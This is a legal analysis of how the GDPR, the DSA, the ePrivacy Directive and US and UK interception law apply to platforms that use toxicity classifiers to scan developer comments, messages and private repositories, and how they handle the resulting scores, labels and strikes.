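In November 2026 the EDPB finished its general guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The guidance warns controllers against treating this ground as a last resort or choosing it because it looks less demanding. A controller must pass three steps and document its assessment before it starts using the data.

A legitimate interest has to be lawful, clearly stated, current and real. "Improving the community" is too vague, but "finding insults and threats in public project discussions to limit the harm to the people they target" is clear enough. The platform can also count the interests of maintainers and other contributors, because the law covers third parties' interests.

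The aim should also relate to the platform's business. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with police to fight crime, because that aim is unrelated to its commercial activity. Keeping discussions usable is much closer to a developer platform's business. Less than 1% of discussions on GitHub are toxic, but that is enough to be a real problem for a large platform. A small service that has never received a complaint would have a weaker case.

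Under the **necessity** test, the platform has to ask whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively. The obvious alternative is to rely on users to report abuse. If the aim is to remove insults within a day, reports might be enough in a well-staffed project. But they cannot spare the target from reading a threat, since someone has to see it before reporting it, and that person is often the target.

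Necessity also limits the data the platform may send to the classifier. In the running example, the platform sends the contributor's username along with the comment, but a model that scores text alone does not need it. Removing all information about authorship could make the classifier less accurate, though, because calling a hack stupid is rude only if someone else wrote the hack. The platform could compare the usernames itself and send the classifier only a flag showing whether the commenter wrote the code. It could also discard low scores immediately.

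The platform then balances its interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB's factors include the effects on those people, their reasonable expectations and any extra safeguards. Scanning public comments has little effect on most contributors if the platform deletes their low scores. The effect on the contributor whose comment scored 0.87 depends on what the platform does next.

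A private reminder would probably pass the test if the platform does not keep the score for other purposes. Hiding the comment is harder to justify, especially if a maintainer needs its technical part, but prompt human review and an easy way to restore the comment would help. An automatic suspension based on this score alone would probably fail, because the comment may be harmless and the contributor could lose access to their work.

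People's expectations depend partly on what the platform tells them and partly on the law. Wünschelbaum argues that the legal duties of those who handle data shape what people can reasonably expect. The DSA is written on the assumption that platforms moderate, and it requires them to describe their tools, so a developer should expect software to check public comments. The same developer might be surprised to learn that the scores influence which projects the platform recommends. Announcing a use is not enough by itself to make it expected, because a platform could then make any use "expected" by adding a line to its privacy policy.

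### The right to object

Under Article 21 GDPR, people can object at any time, for reasons relating to their own situation, to a use of their data that relies on legitimate interests. The platform must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. Showing such grounds is harder than meeting the original test, which let the platform go ahead as long as the person's interests did not outweigh its own.

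If a classifier keeps flagging a subtitle software developer's comments for mentioning ".ass" files, the developer has a strong objection to the scanning. The error affects them far more than most people, and the platform would struggle to show a compelling reason to keep making it. The developer might well drop the objection if the platform changed the classifier to ignore the file extension. While the two sides argue about whose interests prevail, the developer can ask the platform to restrict its use of the data under Article 18 of the GDPR.

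A harasser can object too, but an objection starts an assessment, and a record of threats against a maintainer would normally give the platform compelling grounds to continue. If the platform relied on consent instead, the harasser could withdraw it without giving a reason, and the platform would have to stop whatever it was doing on the basis of that consent.

Platforms must explicitly draw people's attention to this right no later than their first communication with them, and present it separately from other information, so a sentence buried in the terms would not be enough.

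Lena could also object, perhaps to the comment itself, which remains online whatever the classifier does. Granting her objection could mean removing something another person wrote. In a submission to the EDPB, the platform law scholars Martin Husovec and Daphne Keller said it was reasonable to assume that lawmakers did not intend to exclude such requests from the DSA's protections. On that view, the contributor who insulted Lena would still be entitled to reasons for the removal.

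### What the EDPB says about searching for illegal content

On 17 September 2026, the EDPB adopted the final version of Guidelines 3/2025, on how the DSA and the GDPR apply together. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR. The passages on scanning concern Article 7 DSA, which covers providers' voluntary searches for illegal content and the steps they take to comply with the law.

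In its September 2025 draft, the EDPB called legitimate interests the most suitable ground for voluntary searches, because no law requires such searches. It had no doubt that protecting users from illegal content is a legitimate interest, but said the provider must still show that the search is necessary and pass the balancing step, with particular attention to users' expectations and to children. The EDPB also warned that detection tools can have high error rates.

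The draft accepted legal obligation as the ground for action that the law requires, provided the obligation was clear, precise and foreseeable. The law also had to indicate when and under what conditions a measure involving personal data was allowed. The provider had to use the least intrusive of the equally effective means. A provider acting on an official order also had to check that the order met the DSA's requirements.

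The public consultation drew 33 replies, including 18 from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations. The EDPB's consultation report says that respondents supported legitimate interests as a possible ground for voluntary searches. The final version adds a paragraph on those searches, and the report does not describe it as moving away from that ground. The report also mentions no change to the conditions for legal obligation, but its list of changes is not exhaustive.

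The clearest change is in the advice on using personal data for detection. The draft said that, as far as possible, detection "should not involve any processing" of personal data, which was not very practical for comments with usernames attached. Google asked how this fitted with the draft's remark that detection models often need large amounts of training data. The final guidelines acknowledge that finding illegal content often requires personal data.

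Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, objected that the EDPB had taken its conditions for relying on legal obligation from a judgment that concerned when the law may limit fundamental rights and did not interpret this part of the GDPR. Under recital 41 of the GDPR, the law should be clear, precise and foreseeable, so Bitkom's objection is stronger against the conditions that go beyond these three. The dispute matters for platforms answering official orders but makes little difference to toxicity scoring, which no general law requires.

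DOT Europe worried that people would use even minor errors to argue that scanning is unlawful. It wanted the EDPB to treat error rates as one factor in the legitimate interests test, since the technology will improve. That seems right, but it leaves platforms with more to prove. Precision varies so widely between tests on developer text that a platform has to measure errors on its own comments to assess the harm they cause.

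EDRi's *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), by contrast, warned of "lawful-basis inflation", in which companies invoke legal obligation or legitimate interests for anything connected with the DSA. It argued against presuming that large-scale automated moderation is necessary when it creates new risks of error, discrimination and self-censorship. It also said that platforms must not use moderation to obtain data for profiling or advertising.

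EDRi's point about necessity is consistent with the test, which puts the burden on the platform. But the risk of errors doesn't by itself show that a less intrusive method would work equally well. That risk matters mainly in the balancing step, where a platform can reduce it by sending reminders instead of suspending accounts.

In its draft, the EDPB asked providers to take "all necessary steps" to tell people what interest they were pursuing and how they would detect and remove content. Google replied that too much detail would help offenders evade detection. A platform can probably withhold its word lists and exact threshold while telling developers what it looks for, what data it uses and what may happen to a flagged comment.

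### Whether the same reasoning covers rude but lawful comments

The EDPB's draft covered searches for illegal content, which the EDPB noted were only part of content moderation. Google objected to this focus, pointing out that the European Commission's guidance on protecting minors and on elections also addresses lawful but harmful content. It asked the EDPB to accept that providers have a legitimate interest in finding content that breaks their terms.

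Google is probably right that enforcing its own rules can be a legitimate interest even when the comments are legal. Article 6(1)(f) GDPR does not mention illegality, and under the DSA, providers are expected to enforce their rules diligently and proportionately. The same three-step test of legitimate interest, necessity and balancing applies whether the comment is an insult or a death threat.

The balancing step differs for illegal threats and rudeness because a platform that scans for threats is looking for speech the law already prohibits, while one that scans for rudeness is enforcing its own standard against lawful speech. People also disagree more about rudeness, as the competing definitions for developer text show, so the platform will find it harder to say what counts as an error. A platform scanning for rudeness therefore needs milder actions or better safeguards to reach the same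 result in the balancing step.

A single toxicity score makes this difficult because it mixes possible criminal threats with swearing. Most of the flagged pull request comments that Sarker and colleagues confirmed as toxic contained swearing. A platform cannot justify hiding all such comments by pointing to the few that might be criminal threats. It would do better to detect threats separately, with their own threshold and assessment, and treat swearing more leniently or leave it to each project.

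According to the EDPB's consultation report, the final guidelines recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest, which gives platforms another argument for scanning. But this recognition appears in the chapter on reports of illegal content and concerns the rules on automated decisions, so it only modestly supports a platform that wants to scan for sarcasm.

British law makes a similar distinction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests for which a controller can skip the balancing step. The list includes detecting and preventing crime, which could help a platform that needs to scan for criminal threats. A platform that scans to keep discussions polite still has to do the balancing, because that aim is not on the list.

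### Where consent could play a larger role

Consent has a role in some related areas, including private communications, research, and automated decisions, which are generally banned but with explicit consent as one of the exceptions. For public comments, the best argument for giving consent more weight is that a platform relying on legitimate interests makes the first decision about whether its own scanning is justified. A contributor can object, but usually only after that decision. Communities also differ in what they tolerate. Many game developers do not mind swearing, and it seems odd for a platform to protect them from it without asking.

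Consent works best when people check their own writing, as with the browser extension ToxiShield. Commenters choose to install it, can remove it at any time and lose nothing by refusing. A platform that offered the same feature as an option could plausibly rely on consent, at least for the commenter's own data. The feature would help people who sometimes write more sharply than they intend, but someone who means to threaten a maintainer will leave it off.

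Project-level opt-in would let maintainers decide whether to use the classifier and where to set the threshold. This is a sensible way to run a shared space, but a maintainer cannot give GDPR consent on behalf of everyone who comments. Opt-in would still strengthen the case for legitimate interests, because it would show that maintainers want the protection, limit scanning to their projects, and make commenters more likely to expect it if the project's page announces it.

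A project could go further and ask each contributor for consent, holding comments from anyone who refuses until a maintainer reads them. Contributors would have a real choice only if the wait were short. If it took a week, they would agree to scoring just to take part. The manual review would also give maintainers more work, and it would need its own legal ground, since reading and approving comments on a platform uses personal data too.

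User-chosen filters let each reader decide which comments to see. One maintainer might hide every comment that scores above 0.80 while another sees everything, and no comment would disappear for the whole project. The reader's consent would not cover commenters' data, so a platform that scored every comment to run the filters would still need legitimate interests as its legal ground for the scoring. It could reduce the intrusion by running the software on the reader's own device, on the pages the reader opens, without sending scores back.

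The filter would be least useful to the maintainers who receive the most abuse, because they have to read bug reports, and an angry report may describe a serious bug. Hiding a threat from its target also leaves it visible to everyone else, and the target may not find out in time to report it.

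## Scanning private messages and private repositories

A platform that scans public comments can usually rely on its legitimate interests as its legal basis. In the European Union, that basis is probably not enough for private messages, because a second law keeps communications confidential and generally lets outsiders monitor them only if the users agree. If the contributor sends "this hack is stupid" to a maintainer in a direct message instead of posting it on a pull request, the platform would need consent or a specific law that permits the scan, even if it runs the same classifier on the same words.

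### The rule on confidential communications

The ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC) applies through member states' own laws. Its main rule, Article 5(1) on the confidentiality of communications, requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than the users, unless the users concerned consent. The main exception lets member states legislate under Article 15(1) for purposes such as investigating crime. Article 5(1) has no balancing step, so a platform cannot justify scanning by showing that its reasons are good and the intrusion is small.

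Consent means the same here as in the GDPR, so accepting the terms of service is not enough. The directive refers to "users" in the plural, which is most naturally read as requiring consent from both sender and recipient. To check the maintainer's incoming messages, the platform therefore needs the contributor's consent as well as the maintainer's.

In 2006 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took a similar view of email. It advised that providers could filter out viruses and spam to keep their service working, but needed users' consent to search messages for other predetermined content. A toxicity classifier is closer to the second kind of filtering, although a platform could argue that a flood of abusive messages is much like spam.

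The rule still allows other protections. A maintainer who receives an abusive message can report it, because the ban applies only to people outside the conversation. The platform can then assess the reported message under the GDPR. The maintainer could also use a filter that runs on their own device and sends nothing back to the platform.

### How a special rule displaces the GDPR's legal grounds

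The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Inteligo Media* (2025, case C-654/23) shows why a legal ground under the GDPR may not be enough for a platform to scan private content.

According to Reed Smith's *ECJ rules on soft opt-in for freemium newsletters*, the case involved an online news portal that gave people who registered a daily email newsletter and a free account with limited access to articles. Romania's data protection authority fined the publisher for sending the newsletter without valid consent. But Article 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive lets a company email its customers about similar products if it obtained their addresses in the context of a sale and gives them an easy way to opt out.

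The Court held that registering for a free account could count as such a sale. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, it also held that a sender who meets the conditions of Article 13(2) does not also need a legal ground under Article 6(1) GDPR. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, pointed out that this contradicts the earlier view that a GDPR ground was always necessary. ICTRecht's *Inteligo Media* concludes more generally that the ePrivacy Directive takes precedence where it applies, and that the GDPR may not add requirements where the directive already imposes specific obligations.

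The principle in *Inteligo Media*, that a specific rule prevails over the general law, helped the company in that case, but it would restrict a platform that wants to scan private messages. Article 5(1) is also a specific rule, and it requires consent. Under the same principle, a platform could not avoid that requirement by relying on legitimate interests under the general law.

The Court did not rule on Article 5(1), so this is an argument by analogy. But the platform would probably lose even on the older view, under which both laws apply in full. It would need a GDPR ground for using the data and consent under the directive for monitoring the message, and legitimate interests would provide only the GDPR ground. *Inteligo Media* leaves it uncertain whether a platform with valid consent under Article 5(1) still needs to identify a separate GDPR ground.

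### Which private discussions the rule covers

The directive applies to publicly available electronic communications services. The European Electronic Communications Code, the Union's main telecoms law, widened the definition of these services to include messaging apps, internet calls and web-based email from 21 December 2020. The Code defines an interpersonal communications service as one that lets a finite number of people exchange information directly and interactively, where the people who start or join the exchange decide who receives it. The definition excludes services in which messaging is only a minor feature that is inseparable from another service.

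A **direct message** is the easy case because the contributor chooses one recipient, who can reply, and the service exists to carry the message. GitHub has no direct messages, but many software projects also use chat services that have them, such as Discord or Slack.

A chat channel with 5,000 members could count as either public or private. Five thousand is a finite number, so size alone doesn't settle the question. If anyone with a public link can join, the audience is potentially unlimited and the channel is more like a public forum. If an administrator approves each member, it is more like a private conversation, though people who post can't control who is admitted and may not recognise most of the names. A platform that wants to scan such channels would be wise to distinguish them by how people join.

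A **comment in a private repository with three members** has a small audience that the owner chose, and the members use comments to talk to one another. The platform's best argument is that it provides code hosting and that comments are an extra. But under the Code's recitals, the exception for minor features should be read narrowly, and one sign of a minor feature is that users barely use it, whereas developers use review comments all the time. There is therefore a good case for protecting the comment, although the Court of Justice has not decided the point. The case is weaker for the code files in the same repository, which are more like documents in cloud storage than messages.

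The legal protection of comments in a **company's internal code review** depends largely on who runs the software. If the company installs it on its own servers for its own staff, the service is not publicly available and Article 5(1) does not apply. The GDPR and employment law still apply, and employees keep some right to private correspondence at work, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). If the company instead rents space on a commercial platform, any customer can buy the service, and the platform faces the same uncertainty as with the three-member repository.

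### The exemption for child sexual abuse material

Until December 2020, only the GDPR governed companies' searches of private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Once the wider definition took effect that month, providers could no longer rely on the GDPR to continue these searches, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). Facebook then switched off its scanning in the Union.

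The Union responded with a temporary exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, which took effect on 2 August 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the derogation from ePrivacy Directive*. It suspended the confidentiality rule for providers that looked for abuse material or for grooming, in which adults solicit children, but did not require any provider to look. Providers could compare images with a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known material, and use classifiers to look for signs of grooming in text.

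Lawmakers extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026, because they had not agreed on a permanent law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. The Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension, and its talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that members rejected the Commission's proposal in March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and that the exemption lapsed.

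The gap lasted almost four months. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the Parliament voted on a new version on 9 July and adopted five of the 31 proposed amendments. The resulting Regulation 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the participants can read.

The conditions are strict even for this purpose. Before using a technology, a provider must assess its effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority, though companies already scanning had some extra time. Software that scans text must be able only to detect patterns that point to abuse, not to work out what a message is about. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the provider reports it. Providers must also publish their error rates and may keep data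 on a suspected case for no more than 12 months.

The exemption lifts only the ban in the ePrivacy Directive. A provider still needs a legal ground under the GDPR and has to name it in a yearly report. This is compatible with *Inteligo Media*, because the GDPR, as the general law, applies again once the Directive's special rule is lifted.

### Where the permanent law stands

The Commission's original proposal for a permanent law, made in May 2022, would have allowed authorities to order scanning even of encrypted messages. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth round of political talks, in late September 2026, ended without agreement on scanning private chats.

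The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, described in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine countries want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would limit searches to known material and to specific users, with approval in advance. It would accept compulsory detection orders if they were targeted in this way.

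Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law. On 2 December, however, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let providers check messages on users' devices before encryption. Negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary regulation continues to apply until April 2028.

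### Why the exemption never covered toxicity

Both the 2021 regulation and its successor cover only online child sexual abuse. Under the 2026 text, the "sole purpose" of the scanning must be to detect and report such abuse and remove the material, and the recitals leave everything else under the ordinary confidentiality rule. A chat service that already scans for grooming therefore cannot use the same system to score messages for insults. The exemption also does not cover scanning for death threats against an adult maintainer, even though such a threat is a serious crime.

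The regulation also weakens two arguments that a platform might make for scanning without consent. Its recitals treat automated detection as an interference with the privacy of all the service's users, including those whose messages are never flagged, so a platform cannot easily argue that software does not "listen" if no human reads the messages. Lawmakers also thought a special exemption was needed even to protect children from sexual abuse, which weakens the argument that a strong enough interest makes consent unnecessary. Keeping messages polite is a weaker interest, so it seems unlikely to justify scanning without an exemption.

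A member state could perhaps authorise searches for criminal threats under Article 15(1) of the directive, but searches for ordinary rudeness would be very hard to justify under the purposes listed there.

### Interception law in the United Kingdom and the United States

British law gives providers more freedom to scan private messages. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes unauthorised interception a crime, but it lets a provider intercept messages for purposes connected with running its service or offering tools that restrict what people can view or publish. A toxicity filter could plausibly fall within those exceptions, although the platform would still have to comply with the UK GDPR.

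In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act bans intentionally intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but the consent of one party is generally enough. A maintainer who switches on a filter for incoming messages can therefore make the scan lawful under federal law without asking the sender. About a dozen states, including California, Washington and Pennsylvania, generally require consent from all parties. California's statute allows people to sue for $5,000 per violation, so damages could reach billions of dollars for a service with millions of users.

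American courts are more willing than European ones to find consent in terms of service, provided the terms describe the practice clearly. This helps an email provider less than a chat service whose users have all accepted the same terms, because email also arrives from people who never had an account with the provider.

The Wiretap Act also lets providers intercept messages where this is a necessary part of providing the service or protects their rights or property, and a related exception covers interception in the ordinary course of their business. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a suit over Gmail proceed, holding that scanning emails to target advertising was outside the ordinary course of business unless it helped to deliver the messages or was incidental to delivering them. Other judges have read the exception more broadly. Filtering abuse is closer to running a messaging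 service than advertising is, so a platform that scans only for abuse has a better case than Google had.

Many courts apply the Wiretap Act only to messages acquired during transmission. The Stored Communications Act covers messages that a service has stored, and it exempts access that the service authorises. A platform that scores a private comment after saving it therefore runs less risk under federal law than one that scores it in transit.

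Several recent suits concern automated analysis of private communications. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies' customer service lines sued over Google software that transcribed and analysed the calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies. A federal court in California let the case continue because Google allegedly had the capability to use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it had done so. In November 2025, a user alleged in *Thele v. Google* that the company had turned on its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet without consent. Another suit accused LinkedIn of using private messages to train AI, but the plaintiff withdrew it within two weeks in January 2025.

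*Ambriz* matters for any platform that sends private messages to an outside company for scoring, even though these suits are not about moderation. If the contract lets the outside company train its own models on the messages, a court may treat that company as an eavesdropper. The platform can reduce this risk by running the classifier in-house or by prohibiting the company from reusing the data.

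### GitHub's rules for private repositories

GitHub's terms of service have long treated the contents of private repositories as confidential. They allow staff to open one only for reasons set out in the company's privacy statement, which include security, support requests from the owner and legal obligations. GitHub promises to notify owners when it accesses private content, except in cases of automated scanning, security threats and some legal matters. An owner may therefore never learn that software has scanned their repository.

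GitHub's privacy statement has described the scanning as a search for specific items, including access tokens, known malware, known vulnerabilities in the outside code a project uses, and material known to break its terms, such as terrorist content or images of child exploitation. The search uses algorithmic fingerprints, which match previously identified files or patterns. Owners can also switch on features that need further access to their code.

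Unlike fingerprint matching, scoring comments for toxicity requires a classifier to assess the words of every comment, because a new insult has no fingerprint to match. A developer who had read GitHub's description would not expect this in a three-person private repository. GitHub would at least have to tell users before doing it. In the European Union, it would probably also need the consent of everyone in the discussion, unless it could show that review comments are only a minor feature of code hosting.

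## The records a classifier creates about people

Scanning a comment creates new information about its author, and the GDPR also applies to that information, even when the platform has a legal ground for the scan. For example, a platform might hold a contributor's username and some code before they write "kill the child process, this hack is stupid". A week later, it may also hold a score of 0.87, a "toxic" label, a strike against the account, a lower reputation rating and a reviewer's note reading "borderline, leave hidden".

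Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published unusually detailed guidance on such records. The guidance interprets the UK GDPR and isn't binding in the European Union, but most of the relevant wording is the same in the EU's GDPR. In *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?*, the ICO says that the outputs of tools that evaluate users are likely to be personal data. Even recording a decision to take no action against someone uses personal data.

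The 0.87 describes one comment, while a strike count or a reputation rating describes how a person behaves over time. Using software to build such a rating is profiling, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's behaviour or reliability. According to the ICO, a one-off evaluation counts as profiling even if the service deletes the result immediately.

### Why an opinion about someone is personal data

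In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice rejected an argument similar to one a platform might make about the 0.87 score, that it is only a model's assessment of a text. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his marked script. The accountancy institute sent him other documents but withheld the script, saying it contained no personal data.

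The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The term includes "opinions and assessments" that relate to a person, meaning that their content, purpose or effect links them to that person. The Court was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines personal data in nearly the same words.

The platform's score easily meets this test. It assesses something the contributor wrote, the platform uses it to decide whether to act, and the comment may be hidden as a result. The comparison with an exam is imperfect because an exam is meant to assess the candidate, while a classifier assesses a text, but this difference matters little once the platform stores the score against an account.

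*Nowak* is a closer precedent for a classifier's records than *YS and Others* (2014), in which the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. A classifier applies a standard to what someone wrote, as the examiner did in *Nowak*. A platform could still cite *YS and Others* and argue that a classifier resembles an official applying rules to facts.

The Court added that the same information can relate to several people, and that an examiner's comments are also the examiner's personal data. If a reviewer writes "Lena has complained about him before" in a note, the note is therefore personal data about the contributor, Lena and the reviewer. The platform has to consider all three before it discloses or deletes the note.

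### When a score of 0.87 is inaccurate

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose for which the controller uses them. Nowak could not have corrected his wrong answers, because the exam was meant to measure what he knew and his mistakes showed that. The Court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts or the comments misreported the examiner's evaluation.

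By that reasoning, a score of 0.87 is accurate if the model returned 0.87 for the contributor's words. It would be inaccurate if the software had attached it to the wrong account, and arguably also if the contributor had quoted someone else's insult to object to it and the classifier had scored the quotation as the contributor's own words.

A platform keeps a classifier's score to find abuse. Unlike a wrong exam answer, which reveals something true about the candidate, a false positive reveals only a weakness in the classifier. If the platform uses the score to record that a user broke the rules, the accuracy of that record depends on whether they did. The ICO takes this view in *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information in our profiling tools?*. If a user shows that they did not breach the terms of service, the platform must take reasonable steps to correct or erase the record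 without undue delay.

Sometimes nobody can say whether a classifier's label is right. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the ICO gives the offensiveness of a social media post as an example of a question that may have no objectively correct answer. In such cases, a classifier can look highly accurate when it only reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled its test data. This is a real risk with developer text because researchers' definitions differ on swearing, entitlement and self-deprecation.

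The ICO recommends marking classifier outputs as statistically informed guesses and recording which system made them. "Model 3.1 scored this comment 0.87 for insults; nobody has reviewed it" is a much better record than "toxic user". If the platform later finds a flaw in model 3.1, it should record that too. The contributor can also ask the platform to add a note to the record, for instance to explain that a "child process" is a computer program.

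A count of flags can be misleading even if the record accurately shows what the classifier flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of acceptable comments. A maintainer who writes 1,000 acceptable comments a year will collect about 20 wrong flags, while an occasional contributor who writes 50 will collect about one. A rating based on the number of flags would make the maintainer look much ruder. Dividing by the number of comments removes this distortion, but a subtitle developer whose ".ass" files keep triggering the classifier would still have a high rate of wrong flags.

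### Sensitive data in comments and labels

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 GDPR prohibits the use of special category data, which includes data revealing a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The content a toxicity classifier analyses will include such data even if the classifier is not designed to detect it.

Suppose a developer writes in a public issue tracker, "I'm blind, and your new menu is useless with a screen reader." In *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, the ICO says that a service moderating such a direct statement by an identifiable user is processing special category data, even if it doesn't intend to. Although a classifier score of 0.64 doesn't reveal anything about the developer's sight, the comment stored with it reveals that the developer is blind.

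The most useful exception here is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice read it narrowly in *Meta Platforms* (2023, case C-252/21), requiring that people have clearly chosen, knowing the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of others. A developer who mentions their own blindness on an issue in a public repository has probably made that choice. The exception would not cover the same remark in a private repository, or a colleague's public comment about the developer's sight.

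The exception also does not permit every later use. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. A platform that scans the blind developer's comment for abuse could not rely on the exception to compile a list of developers with disabilities.

A label can be harder to justify than the comment it describes. If someone aims a homophobic insult at a maintainer and the platform files it under "attack on a gay person", the platform has recorded a claim about the maintainer's sexual orientation, although the maintainer may never have disclosed it and may not be gay.

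The Court interprets Article 9 broadly enough to cover this. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the online publication of declarations of interests by heads of publicly funded bodies, including their partners' names. The Court held that such declarations were special category data because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In *Meta Platforms* it applied similar reasoning to records of the websites people visit, and added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company wanted to obtain it.

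The ICO's test gives more weight to intention. If a moderator could guess someone's religion from their clothes in a picture, the ICO says the service is not processing special category data unless it means to make that inference or treat the person differently because of it. The label "attack on a gay person" would probably count as special category data even under this test, because the platform chose it and may punish such attacks more severely.

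The platform could instead label the comment "homophobic abuse". People also aim homophobic insults at straight colleagues, so one can infer much less about the target from this label. The platform may still need an Article 9 exception for the comment itself, and asking the target for explicit consent before reading the comment is impractical.

The exception for substantial public interest is a better candidate, but it must have a basis in law. The EDPB has recognised that moderation serves such an interest, though in the context of illegal content. In Britain, the platform would have to meet one of 23 statutory conditions. The ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?* lists three that may be relevant: preventing or detecting unlawful acts, meeting regulatory requirements, and safeguarding children and people at risk. None of the three obviously covers moderating a code review for politeness.

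The EDPB reports that one respondent to its consultation objected to applying Article 9 to sensitive data that a service processes incidentally, because this could hinder the removal of harmful content. The objection has some force, since software can't detect that a comment mentions an illness without processing it. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court let search engines apply the prohibition on processing sensitive data when someone asks them to remove a result, rather than check every page in advance. In *Russmedia*, however, it expected an online marketplace to identify sensitive adverts before publishing them. It is therefore unclear how far a platform can rely on the search engine approach for comments it scans, and it would be a poor defence for labels the platform creates itself.

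### When a label becomes data about a crime

Article 10 GDPR restricts the use of personal data relating to criminal convictions and offences. A private platform can use such data only if the law authorises it and provides safeguards. The ICO says the data can include suspicions and allegations, so a platform may hold it even if no court has convicted anyone.

The ICO says that whether a judgement that content is illegal counts as criminal offence data under Article 10 "depends on the specific circumstances". It probably depends mainly on whether the record links an identifiable person to a suspected offence. If a classifier gives "kill the child process" a score of 0.91 for "threat" and the platform uses the score only to order a review queue, the case for applying Article 10 is weak. If a reviewer writes "death threat, probably criminal, reported to police" on someone's account, the record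 is an allegation of a crime and Article 10 very likely applies.

The label "hate speech" is ambiguous because many platforms ban more of it than the criminal law does. A platform can reduce this ambiguity by recording which of its own rules a comment broke, and noting suspected illegality only when it has assessed the comment against the law. A reviewer would then record an insult as a breach of contract if they removed it under a civility rule, and as a suspected offence if they removed it as a criminal insult under German law. Renaming the label won't help if staff use "rule 2" as a code for suspected criminals.

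Strikes resemble the penalty points that some countries give drivers. In a Latvian case from 2021 (C-439/19), the Court held that Article 10 covers penalty points for road traffic offences, even though Latvian law did not class the offences as criminal. A strike for rudeness differs because it records a breach of a private company's terms.

The DSA also provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible criminal offences, according to its recital 56, which the EDPB (2025) cited in its draft guidelines. The DSA can support recording a reported threat and the action taken on it, but not rating how likely each developer is to threaten someone.

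### Which records to keep after restoring a comment

Under the GDPR, a platform may hold only the personal data it needs and must delete or anonymise them when it no longer needs them. The ICO's *How do we ensure data minimisation in our content moderation?* suggests limiting what moderators see by using access controls and replacing names with reference numbers. Reference numbers give developers only limited protection, because anyone can paste a public comment into a search box and find its author. They still stop a reviewer from being swayed by a familiar name. Hiding the contributor's reputation rating would also help prevent bias.

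The law sets no fixed storage periods for moderation records. In *How long should we keep personal information for?*, the ICO says that services must not keep data indefinitely "just in case". A company that only classifies content may not need to keep any data after the analysis, while one that handles appeals may need to keep it for longer.

In *Nowak*, the Court said that an exam body generally no longer needs to keep a script that identifies the candidate once the exam procedure has closed and nobody can challenge the result. For moderation, the equivalent point comes when the contributor can no longer challenge the decision. The DSA requires platforms covered by its complaint rules to accept complaints for at least six months.

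Suppose the platform hides the contributor's comment on 1 March. The contributor complains, explaining that they wrote the "stupid" hack themselves, and a reviewer restores the comment on 8 March. The platform could then handle its records as follows, though the periods are suggestions.

| Record | What the platform does | How long it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Erases it | Not at all |
| Reputation rating | Recalculates it without the flag | Only the corrected rating remains |
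| Score and "toxic" label | Removes them from the account and puts them in a restricted case file marked "overturned" | Until 8 September |
| Complaint and reviewers' notes | Keeps them in the same file | Until 8 September, or until any dispute ends |
| Instruction not to hide the comment again | Attaches it to the comment | Until someone edits or deletes the comment |
| Error statistics | Adds one wrong flag to the total, without text or username | Indefinitely |

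If the platform erased everything on 8 March, the next scan might hide the comment again. The contributor may also want evidence, for instance to show that they lost paid work while the comment was hidden. Under Article 18 GDPR, they can ask the platform to preserve data they need for a legal claim and not use it for anything else.

The platform may also keep data it needs to defend itself against legal claims. National time limits for bringing claims can run for years, so a cautious lawyer might want to keep every case file that long. But if a comment was restored within a week and there is no sign of a dispute, keeping its file for years looks much like keeping data just in case.

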